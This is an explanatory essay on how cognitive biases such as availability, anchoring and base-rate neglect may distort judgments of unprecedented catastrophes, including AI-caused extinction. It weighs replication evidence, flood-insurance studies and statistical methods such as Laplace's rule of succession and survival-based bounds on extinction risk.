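# Cognitive biases that blunt perception of unprecedented catastrophic risks

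## What are cognitive biases, and how would they affect judgments of catastrophe?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. Psychologists have described many such biases since the early 1970s, mostly by giving people small puzzles about things like words, dice and strangers' jobs. Some writers think these biases also make people underrate disasters that have never happened, especially human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky made that argument at length in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008).

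Writers on catastrophic risk most often blame a few habits of thought. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and there are no examples of human extinction to recall. They reject claims that sound bizarre without weighing the evidence (the absurdity heuristic). They expect better outcomes than the evidence supports (optimism bias), and they give little weight to the size of a harm (scope insensitivity). They also have to estimate the chance of extinction without a base rate, a record of how often such events have happened. Public calm about a catastrophe is poor evidence that the danger is small if these habits do blunt perception, but if they don't, the people who worry about extinction have dismissed their critics without answering them.

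### The heuristics and biases programme

The Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded the study of "heuristics and biases" in the early 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives quick and often good answers. Tversky and Kahneman looked for questions on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, then tested whether people gave that answer or the right one.

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous puzzle, which Yudkowsky retells, describes Linda, a single, outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. When 88 undergraduates ranked eight statements about her by probability, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". But the first cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). They attributed the error to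 judging probability by resemblance. The description fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so adding feminism made the statement seem more likely.

The students' ranking counts as a mistake because it breaks a rule of probability. In other experiments, the standard is a known fact or consistency between answers. In one, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. The wheel's number was random, so it should not have influenced the estimates, whatever the true percentage was. Psychologists call this influence anchoring.

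No one can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction against a record of outcomes, so most of the available standards test whether judgments are consistent with each other. Inconsistency shows that something is wrong with a set of judgments, but not that they are too low.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has attacked the programme's standards since the early 1990s. On one influential view, probability is a property of repeated events, so a single statement about Linda has no probability that students could get wrong. The students may also be reading the question reasonably. In ordinary talk "probable" often means "plausible", and a listener who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When experimenters ask instead how many out of a hundred women like Linda are bank tellers,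 and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error becomes much rarer. Gigerenzer argues more broadly that simple shortcuts suit the conditions in which people normally use them, and that many supposed errors are sensible responses to those conditions that look foolish only in puzzles designed to make the shortcuts fail.

Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in a 1996 reply that they had themselves reported in 1983 the effect of asking about frequencies, and that they had never claimed the errors were universal. Several of their original demonstrations used frequency questions and still produced biases. People also have to bet, insure and vote on single events, so it is fair to expect their beliefs about those events to be consistent with one another.

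One of their older experiments addresses the objection that participants misunderstood the word "probable", because the task didn't use it. Participants were told that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times. They picked a sequence and won $25 if it turned up. The choices included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so whenever the longer wins, the shorter does too. Yet 65% of 125 students, playing for real money, chose the longer, apparently because it has more green in it.

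So the errors occur, and researchers mostly dispute how often they matter outside the laboratory. Extinction is a hard case for both sides. If shortcuts work because they fit familiar surroundings, they could fail when an event has no precedent. But Gigerenzer's doubt about single-event probabilities also applies most strongly to extinction, because it can happen only once.

### From puzzles to global risks

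A 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, covers about ten biases in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Its opening example is Substance P, an imaginary explosive that would wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal hit it. In the example, the world's leading expert estimates the threshold at around 4,000 terawatts. The expert is 99% sure that it is above 500 terawatts and 99% sure that it is below 80,000, and calls 10 terawatts impossible.

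Yudkowsky notes that a well-known 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety used this procedure, but people who start with a best guess and adjust outwards, as the expert did, tend to stop too soon. In one experiment, participants gave ranges for 1,000 unknown quantities, and they thought each range had a 98% chance of containing the true value. About 20 of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. If the expert on Substance P is anything like those participants, "impossible" deserves much less trust than it seems to.

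Every argument in the chapter applies a finding about everyday quantities to a catastrophe. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed, and wrote that there should be one. He was far more confident in the findings themselves, telling readers who doubted them that researchers had already tried the obvious variations and that the results were "found to be robust". He also warned against using the research selectively on one's opponents.

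Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), cognitive scientists at Carleton University, extended the project to advanced AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*. They start from a catalogue of more than 200 named biases, which they call untidy because some are the same bias under different names and there is no agreed account of what causes which. They picked the biases that seemed most relevant to AI and dropped those with weaker evidence or no convincing example. For each, they describe how it might distort people's views of AI and its risks and their choice of what to work on, then suggest remedies and experiments.

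The claims in that paper are tentative. It is a literature review and runs none of the experiments it proposes. In one of them, researchers would ask people where they first and last heard about advanced AI, have them rate how negative or positive each occasion was, and test whether those two occasions predict their present attitude better than the ones in between. Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that first impressions shape views of AI risk is a reasonable guess from research on memory for lists.

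### Four places where perception can fail

The claim that people are biased about catastrophe can mean several different things. Suppose a government spends nothing to prevent a disaster that could kill everyone. Its officials may never have imagined the event. They may have imagined it but greatly underestimated its probability. They may have estimated the probability reasonably well but still treat eight billion deaths as not much worse than eight million. Or they may judge both the probability and the harm correctly but give the disaster no priority, because no department is responsible for it or because they expect another country to deal with it.

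A catastrophic risk may receive no money because people fail to imagine the event, misjudge its probability, undervalue its size, or give it low priority. The lack of money alone doesn't show which of these happened, and we can infer little about one from evidence about another. For example, an experiment in which people pay almost the same to prevent a small harm and a large one tests how they value harms, but not whether they misjudge probabilities.

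Yudkowsky's example for priority is the bystander effect. In a classic experiment, smoke seeped into a waiting room through a small vent. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who calmly ignored it. The usual explanation has two parts. People feel less responsible for acting when they are in a group, which is a failure of priority. They also take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, which affects a different step, their estimate of the danger.

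A danger's priority also depends on what prevention would cost and whether it would work, so a person can rank a real danger low without making an error.

### How well does the research hold up?

Yudkowsky gave his assurance about robustness before psychologists began checking their literature on a large scale. They check it by replication, which means repeating a study with new participants to see whether the result recurs. The usual criterion is statistical significance, which by convention means a result that would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. Significance doesn't show how large an effect is, so researchers also report an effect size. One common measure is the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. Another is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely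 individuals vary. A d of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) was the first big check of whether published psychology findings replicate. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies published in three leading journals in 2008. Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results. If all of those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have been significant again, but 35 (36%) were. The average effect size fell from r = 0.40 in the original studies to r = 0.20 in the replications.

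Publication bias explains at least some of that fall. Journals prefer positive results, so studies that find no effect tend to stay unpublished, and published studies are disproportionately those in which chance enlarged the effect. The typical original study here was small, equivalent to about 55 people. In a study of that size, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.26 to reach significance, so if the true correlation is 0.20, every significant result overstates it.

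The main defence is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis, method and planned analysis before collecting any data. They then cannot keep changing the analysis until they get a significant result, and others can see if a result goes unreported. The replication teams preregistered their studies and reported every outcome.

The newest large replication project, published in April 2026, had similar results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Results replicated for 49% of the papers, and for 49% of the 58 psychology papers among them. The median effect size fell from r = 0.25 in the original studies to r = 0.10 in the replications. The replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 definitions of success was used.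 Tyner and colleagues also reported a combined replication rate of about half for earlier projects, including several of the "Many Labs" studies.

None of these figures is specific to judgment tasks. The Open Science Collaboration found that 50% of findings in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with 25% in social psychology, but one of its main sources for the cognitive studies was a journal of learning and memory.

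Better evidence comes from the first Many Labs project. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten replicated consistently. Four of those ten come from research on judgment and choice. Two are anchoring and framing, where people choose differently between the same two programmes against a deadly disease when the outcomes are described as lives saved instead of deaths. In the gambler's fallacy task, people who imagine seeing a man roll three sixes guess that he had been rolling for longer than people who imagine a different roll do. In the sunk-cost task, people are keener to sit through a freezing football match if they paid for the ticket.

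| Task | Original effect (d) | Effect in Many Labs (d) | Samples with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| Framing | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.69 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50% |

The original anchoring study used a different design, so that comparison is loose. Even so, these are strong results. By contrast, the project found effects of about zero in its two outright failures, which tested claims that a glimpse of a flag or of banknotes shifts political attitudes. But Klein and colleagues did not choose their 13 effects at random, and they knew beforehand that some were reliable.

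A team at the University of Hong Kong, coordinated by Gilad Feldman, has tried to replicate a longer list of classic findings. *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) reports 23 successes (59%), 3 partial successes, 6 inconclusive results and 7 likely failures. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers a later batch, which mixes judgment research with social psychology. Sixteen of the 28 replications (57%) succeeded. Forecasters betting on the outcomes had expected 70%, although with so few studies the gap could be due to chance. The team chose its targets partly for their influence, so these rates may not hold for lesser-known findings.

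Anchoring can therefore be called robust, but the word overstates the reliability of judgment research as a whole. Findings in the field seem to replicate somewhat better than those in psychology overall, but a well-known effect still has a fair chance of shrinking or failing to appear when someone repeats the study.

### Three tests

An argument that runs from a laboratory bias to the neglect of extinction has to pass three tests.

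**Does the finding replicate?** Each bias needs its own replication record, with effect sizes, because an average for the whole field doesn't show whether any one bias replicates. As Tyner and colleagues stress, a result that replicates every time can still be misinterpreted. For example, Kahneman and Gigerenzer disagree about why students rank "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", and replicating that ranking won't by itself show who is right.

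Most experiments on these biases concern familiar risks, modest sums of money or harms that fall on only some people. A bias that is real in those settings could weaken, vanish or grow when the event is unprecedented and would affect everyone. Only studies of how people judge such events can show whether it does.

A bias can make judgments of risk less accurate without making them too low. Roy-Stang and Davies give the availability heuristic as an example. Someone who has just seen a film about killer robots may overestimate the danger of AI, while someone who has just seen one about benevolent machines may underestimate it.

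## Do people underestimate dangers they have never experienced?

Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened. This suggestion relies on the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) tested in *Availability* using letters of the alphabet.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. A typical text has twice as many words with K in third place, such as "lake", as words that start with K. But 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that each letter was twice as common in first place as in third. The results were the same in a version that paid people for accuracy. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that words starting with K come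 to mind more easily, and people take that ease as a sign that there are more of them.

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples of it. This shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency, such as publicity or personal experience, affects recall.

The letters were not a fair sample, though. Tversky and Kahneman chose all five from the only eight consonants that, by the word count they used, are more common in third place than in first. Someone who has noticed that most consonants are more common at the start of words, and assumes the same of K, will get the question wrong without using ease of recall. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested two precise versions of the availability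 explanation against rival ones. Neither version predicted people's estimates well. The estimates mostly followed the true frequencies but were too close to the average.

### Ease of recall and number of examples

Availability can mean the number of examples a person recalls or how easy it feels to recall them. In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two by asking people to describe either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Most people can think of six fairly easily but struggle to think of twelve. Those who described twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, even though they had given more evidence of assertiveness.

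Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies of this effect. It seems to be real, and was medium-sized on average, but correcting for publication bias reduced it by up to a third. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect.

The availability heuristic could make people underestimate or overestimate an unprecedented danger such as extinction, depending on whether they judge by how many examples they remember or by how easily they can imagine it. People who count remembered examples will find none for any unprecedented catastrophe, and will probably think all of them very unlikely. But if they judge by ease, they may find a robot uprising easy to picture after seeing several in films, and may overestimate its probability. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for judgments based on imagination when they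 suggested that people judge a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways it could happen.

### What people believe about causes of death

The best-known application of availability to risk is a set of experiments from Oregon, reported in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In these experiments, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared pairs of causes of death and judged which killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

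In another experiment, students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the experimenters told one group that 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and told the other that 1,000 died by electrocution. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge guesses.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate (vehicle group) | Average estimate (electrocution group) |
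|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Strokes | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Among causes that were about equally common, students gave higher estimates for dramatic ones like tornadoes and homicide than for quiet ones like asthma and diabetes. A new group of students read a warning that publicity and vividness distort such estimates, but did no better than students who had not read it.

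The first pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people underestimate dangers they have not experienced. The students thought smallpox killed dozens of people a year in the United States, where no one had died of it since 1949. But because the true number was zero, any mistake had to be an overestimate.

People's estimates of deaths will tend to look too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common ones, even if their errors are random. This is an example of regression to the mean: when two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) repeated the estimation task in Germany and found the same pattern. When they reversed the analysis and predicted the true number of deaths from people's estimates, people seemed to underestimate rare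 causes and overestimate common ones. Random error explained much of the apparent bias, but not all of it, since the curves from the two analyses were not mirror images.

### Does the news distort these judgments?

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers explained the second pattern. Their local paper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. In a 1979 follow-up, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared people's errors with coverage in two newspapers and, according to Yudkowsky, found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. The original 1978 study found lower correlations, from 0.56 to 0.59, between people's errors and the number of deaths reported.

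Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that no one had statistically tested whether people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes. He reanalysed the 1978 data and the only two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. The media gave too much attention to dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated those deaths only in the 1978 data. The combined results were about seven times as likely if people treated dramatic and undramatic causes alike as if they did not.

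Media coverage also did not predict people's estimates in the two later studies, but the number of deaths they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted estimates in all three. Hertwig and colleagues had found something similar in 2005. Recalled deaths in a person's own circle predicted judgments well, while two measures of ease, based on how often a cause appears in print and how quickly people recognise its name, did worse overall.

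Pachur's result is not conclusive, because the three groups had only 45 to 85 members each and he co-authored both later studies. But eight further datasets without media measures were mostly consistent with it. The result also concerns only estimates of how many people die, so the news could still affect how much people worry.

If Pachur is right, the newspaper explanation is a poor basis for claims about catastrophic risk, but Yudkowsky's argument may be stronger. People who judge risks by recalling deaths in their own circle will recall none from engineered pandemics or hostile AI, however many articles they have read.

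### Floods and insurance

Most of the evidence on how people judge dangers they haven't experienced comes from floods. The geographer Robert Kates, quoted by Yudkowsky, reported in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". Managers seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit on the losses they should worry about. Larger floods were possible, but managers didn't plan for them because they had not seen one.

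Dams and levees seem to make people underestimate floods even more, by preventing the small ones that would remind them of the danger. Burton, Kates and White reported in 1978 that building dams and levees makes floods rarer but increases average yearly damage, because the floods that still happen are so much more destructive. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign of false security. That may be part of the explanation, but building on better-protected land can also be sensible if the land is valuable enough to justify an occasional large loss.

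Many people also refuse flood insurance, even when the government subsidises it so heavily that it costs far less than the expected payouts. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) used records of floods and insurance policies from across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then gradually fell back to its old level. People in places that had not flooded, but that shared a television market with places that had, also bought more insurance, though the increase was about a third as large. Residents can learn only a little from one flood about the chance of the next, so they probably need insurance as much in the tenth year as in the second, and the most likely reason they drop it is that they forget the flood.

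Still, people can go without insurance for reasons unrelated to memory. They may find the premium too expensive, or they may expect the government to pay for the damage, a problem Trout (2025) calls "charity hazard" in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Some of the jump in insurance purchases after a flood may also come from rules that require recipients of federal aid to buy insurance. All of these people may judge the chance of a flood correctly.

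Experts with formal models can make a mistake similar to the flood-plain managers'. Yudkowsky gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates in economics. The fund had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money. Its model gave a negligible probability to the conditions that arose in 1998, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day. The founders had plenty of data and didn't need to rely on memory, but the data came from past markets that hadn't had a crisis like that one.

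### Learning from experience and from descriptions

People can underestimate rare events even when their memory is perfect. Suppose a valley has a 1% chance of flooding each year, independently of other years. If many people each watch a different valley like this for 20 years, about 82% of them (0.99²⁰) will see no flood, and anyone who relies only on that record will put the risk at zero. The other 18% will see at least one flood. A single flood in 20 years suggests a yearly risk of 5%, which is five times too high. The estimates are right on average, but most people's are too low. People in the same valley can't correct each other, because they have all seen the same thing.

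Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues (2004) studied this effect in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Some participants read the odds of two options. Others learned the odds by clicking two buttons as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. In one problem, people could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking.

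The main reason is that many participants probably never saw the big loss. The typical participant clicked about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. After seven clicks on the risky button, there is a 48% chance of not having seen the big loss.

Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that the gap was robust, though its size depended on the kind of gamble. Small samples were its largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability would predict.

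Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1979 that people tend to give a small probability more weight than it deserves when they read about it. This other half of the gap matters just as much for extinction, which people can only read or hear about.

People often have both a description of a risk and a record of safe experience with it. Greg Barron, Stephen Leider and Jennifer Stack (2008) studied this combination in *The Effect of Safe Experience on a Warnings' Impact*. Their participants made repeated choices that carried a rare risk. Those who received a warning only after a run of safe choices responded to it less than those who received it at the start. The participants who were warned late were closer to the position of someone who hears that AI could kill everyone after using it for years without harm, although the losses in the experiment were small amounts of money.

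### Near misses

Near misses can make people less wary of a disaster they have never experienced, even though they show that it is possible. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) found that participants judged the manager of a space mission that had narrowly escaped failure much as they judged one whose mission had simply succeeded. People who knew of earlier near misses also took more risks themselves.

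The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) used scenarios about hurricanes and oil drilling. People became less careful when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions when the description made clear that disaster had almost happened.

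But a near miss is easier to recognise afterwards. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, there were warning signs about the seals that failed. Yudkowsky points out that preventing the accident would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious at the time, not only the one that turned out to matter. Looking only at that warning makes prevention seem much easier than it would have been.

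Even near misses with human extinction are scarce. A footnote in Yudkowsky's chapter mentions the eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, over 70,000 years ago, which some researchers thought had reduced humanity to a few thousand people. Later archaeological finds have cast doubt on that claim. Either way, the eruption happened long before writing, so it can't have shaped anyone's memory of the danger.

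### From floods to extinction

Yudkowsky extends the argument from floods to extinction in one sentence, which makes only the tentative claim that people may tend to underestimate the risk of extinction.

Because floods recur, a town that has never had a severe one can look at the town downstream, or at a river gauge with a century of readings. People in the flood studies neglected a danger when better evidence was available, so we can judge them wrong by that evidence. There is no such record for human extinction. The fact that it has never happened is some evidence of safety, but how much is a hard statistical question.

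Kates's finding also concerns size, since managers who had seen small floods failed to imagine a bigger one. The comparison with extinction works best for dangers that come in many sizes, like pandemics and volcanic eruptions. Someone who lived through Covid-19 might well treat it as the worst that a pandemic can do. The comparison works less well for a catastrophe caused by AI, which would not be just a larger version of a familiar accident, though people who have seen only minor chatbot failures might still treat those as the limit.

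Experiments on described risks suggest that people give too much weight to small probabilities they read about, rather than too little, so someone who reads that the chance of extinction this century is 1% might overreact. But those experiments ask people to accept the stated probability, while people who hear about extinction may disbelieve the number or never hear one.

The flood evidence makes Yudkowsky's claim plausible but does little to prove it. It is most convincing about people who rarely think about extinction and have only a long run of ordinary years to go on, and much weaker about people who read or hear about the danger every week.

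### What fills the gap for AI

Most people have seen AI catastrophes only in fiction. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky reported that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first response was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

He objected that people cite the plot of *The Terminator* as if it were a historical case, asking whether building a very smart AI didn't lead to nuclear war in the film. They know the film is fiction, and he noted that no one who had seen it hid in a shelter on the date of its nuclear war. He caught himself making the same mistake when someone used a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing over the medical history of someone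 who didn't exist.

The essay gives two main reasons why stories are bad evidence. First, writers choose events that are fun to watch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because that would make a dull film, even though it may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots. Second, a story has to settle on one version of events, while a forecast should spread its probability over many. Starting with the question "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" gives one very specific future far more attention than the evidence justifies.

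On this account, fiction could make people overestimate the likelihood of a robot war and overlook a quieter disaster. It might also make the whole subject seem like entertainment. The essay therefore predicts that people will picture the wrong catastrophe, but it gives less indication of whether they will overestimate or underestimate the overall likelihood of catastrophe.

The evidence in the essay is mostly anecdotal. Yudkowsky also cites priming research, which he describes as showing that a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence probability estimates, and asks how much damage a two-hour film must do. That comparison looks weaker now because the flag and banknote priming effects both failed outright in the Many Labs replication project.

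Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that repetition also affects how people perceive risk, since people tend to believe claims they hear often. Repeated headlines about extinction could make people more worried than the evidence warrants, and repeated assurances from companies that their products are safe could make them less worried. Pachur's work gives some reason to doubt that the media influence judgments of risk so strongly. But his participants could draw on deaths among people they knew, which no one can do for an AI catastrophe.

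Few studies have tested the influence of science fiction directly, and the best-known ones are about robots. *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, by S. Shyam Sundar, T. Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung (2016), surveyed 379 older adults and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots, though people who like robots may simply watch more films about them. *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots*, by Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015), reported an experiment in which people who read a short story before meeting a humanlike robot found the robot less eerie than people who had not read the story. Neither study measured how likely people thought a catastrophe was, and someone can be comfortable in a room with a robot and still think that AI could one day kill everyone.

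## How can the probability of an unprecedented event be estimated?

People with no memory of a catastrophe could estimate its probability from statistics, which usually means starting from a base rate. Many people make mistakes even when they have one. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, describes a test that misses a disease in fewer than 1% of the people who have it. A patient called Jones tests negative. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 people with Jones's symptoms have the disease. The test will miss about 10 of them and clear the one healthy person, so about 10 of the 11 people who test negative are ill. Someone who ignored the base rate would wrongly conclude that Jones is 99% certain to be healthy.

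Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. It is a bias because the person ignores a number they know and that the rules of probability require them to use. Having no base rate is a gap in the evidence, and clear thinking alone won't fill it. For example, there is no record of extinctions caused by AI, so nobody can be neglecting one. But people can still handle the gap badly, for instance by treating a past without disasters as proof that the risk is zero.

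### The rule of succession

The best-known way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened k times in n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that, before any trials, an event's probability p is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After n trials without the event, each value of p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the event would not occur in n trials if that value were correct. The weighted average of p is then 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

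*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. The rule therefore gives a chance of extinction in the next century of 1/2,002, or about 0.05%. But for a technology that has existed for one year, the rule gives a one in three chance that it will cause extinction in the next year. It would give the same answer for a year-old model of toaster. With only one trial, the result depends almost entirely on Laplace's starting assumption, which amounts to a 50% chance of disaster in the first trial.

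The length chosen for a trial also affects the estimate when the record is short. For a technology that has existed for 100 years without a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in the next century is one in three if a trial lasts a century, but about 50% if a trial lasts a year. With a record of 200,000 years, both trial lengths give a 0.05% chance for the next century.

A more serious difficulty is choosing the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Past centuries are a sensible class for asteroids, which hit the Earth about as often now as they did in the Stone Age. For AI, the class could be centuries of human existence, years since the first computer, earlier inventions that people feared, or species that met a more capable competitor. The last looks ominous, since our ancestors probably drove some other human species extinct.

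Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared several reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on the classes and how they were combined. Freitas Groff concluded that there is a case for concern that doesn't rely on speculation, but that most classes don't support odds of doom above 50%. The estimated chance that AGI takes control of the resources humans now control was much higher, at 5% to 60%.

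Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject such estimates altogether in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see the numbers as speculation that looks like measurement, and point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about risks like alien invasion. A range from one in 10,000 to one in six supports their complaint, because a government could use it to justify almost any budget. But the range is also a reason to doubt extreme confidence. Someone nearly certain of doom or of safety must be relying on an argument about how AI works, because past cases don't justify that certainty.

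### What long survival rules out

The record is much more useful for natural dangers. If the risk of extinction had been 0.1% per century, humans would have had a 13.5% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries (0.999²⁰⁰⁰), so we would have been a little lucky. At 1% per century, the chance would have been about two in a billion.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to set limits on the risk from all natural causes together. A survival record covers even hazards that nobody has discovered, which an estimate made by listing hazards and adding up their probabilities could leave out.

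"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which makes the chance of surviving t years e^(−μt). It then calculates how high μ would have to be for humanity to have had only a one-in-ten or one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long.

| Survival record | Yearly risk that makes survival a 1-in-10 fluke | Yearly risk that makes survival a 1-in-a-million fluke |
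|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1% per century, and 1 in 870,000 is about 0.01%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the yearly risk is below 1 in 14,000, and likely that it is below 1 in 87,000.

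People can easily misread these figures the way they misread Jones's test. One in a million is the chance of surviving this long if the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, not the chance that the risk is that high. As Thomas points out, someone who was already convinced that natural risks were enormous could still think them fairly high after seeing the same record.

But there is little reason to start with that conviction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found their limits consistent with other evidence. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. The typical human-like species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for missing fossils. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Very large volcanic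 eruptions are more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but at that rate our species has already survived about a dozen.

The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. People survived 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, so that record is no evidence of how long they will survive with them. The limits still provide a check on estimates for dangers that are partly natural. For example, air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. If a natural disease now has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions must have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

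Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human activity probably poses a greater risk than natural causes, though they acknowledge that the evidence is thin. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If a nuclear war had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. Both Kennedy's odds and the 1 in 1,000 figure are guesses.

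### The anthropic shadow

People can look back only on a past they survived, and some researchers think this makes the past look safer than it was. Statisticians call this kind of distortion an observation selection effect. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this effect leads scientists to underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes.

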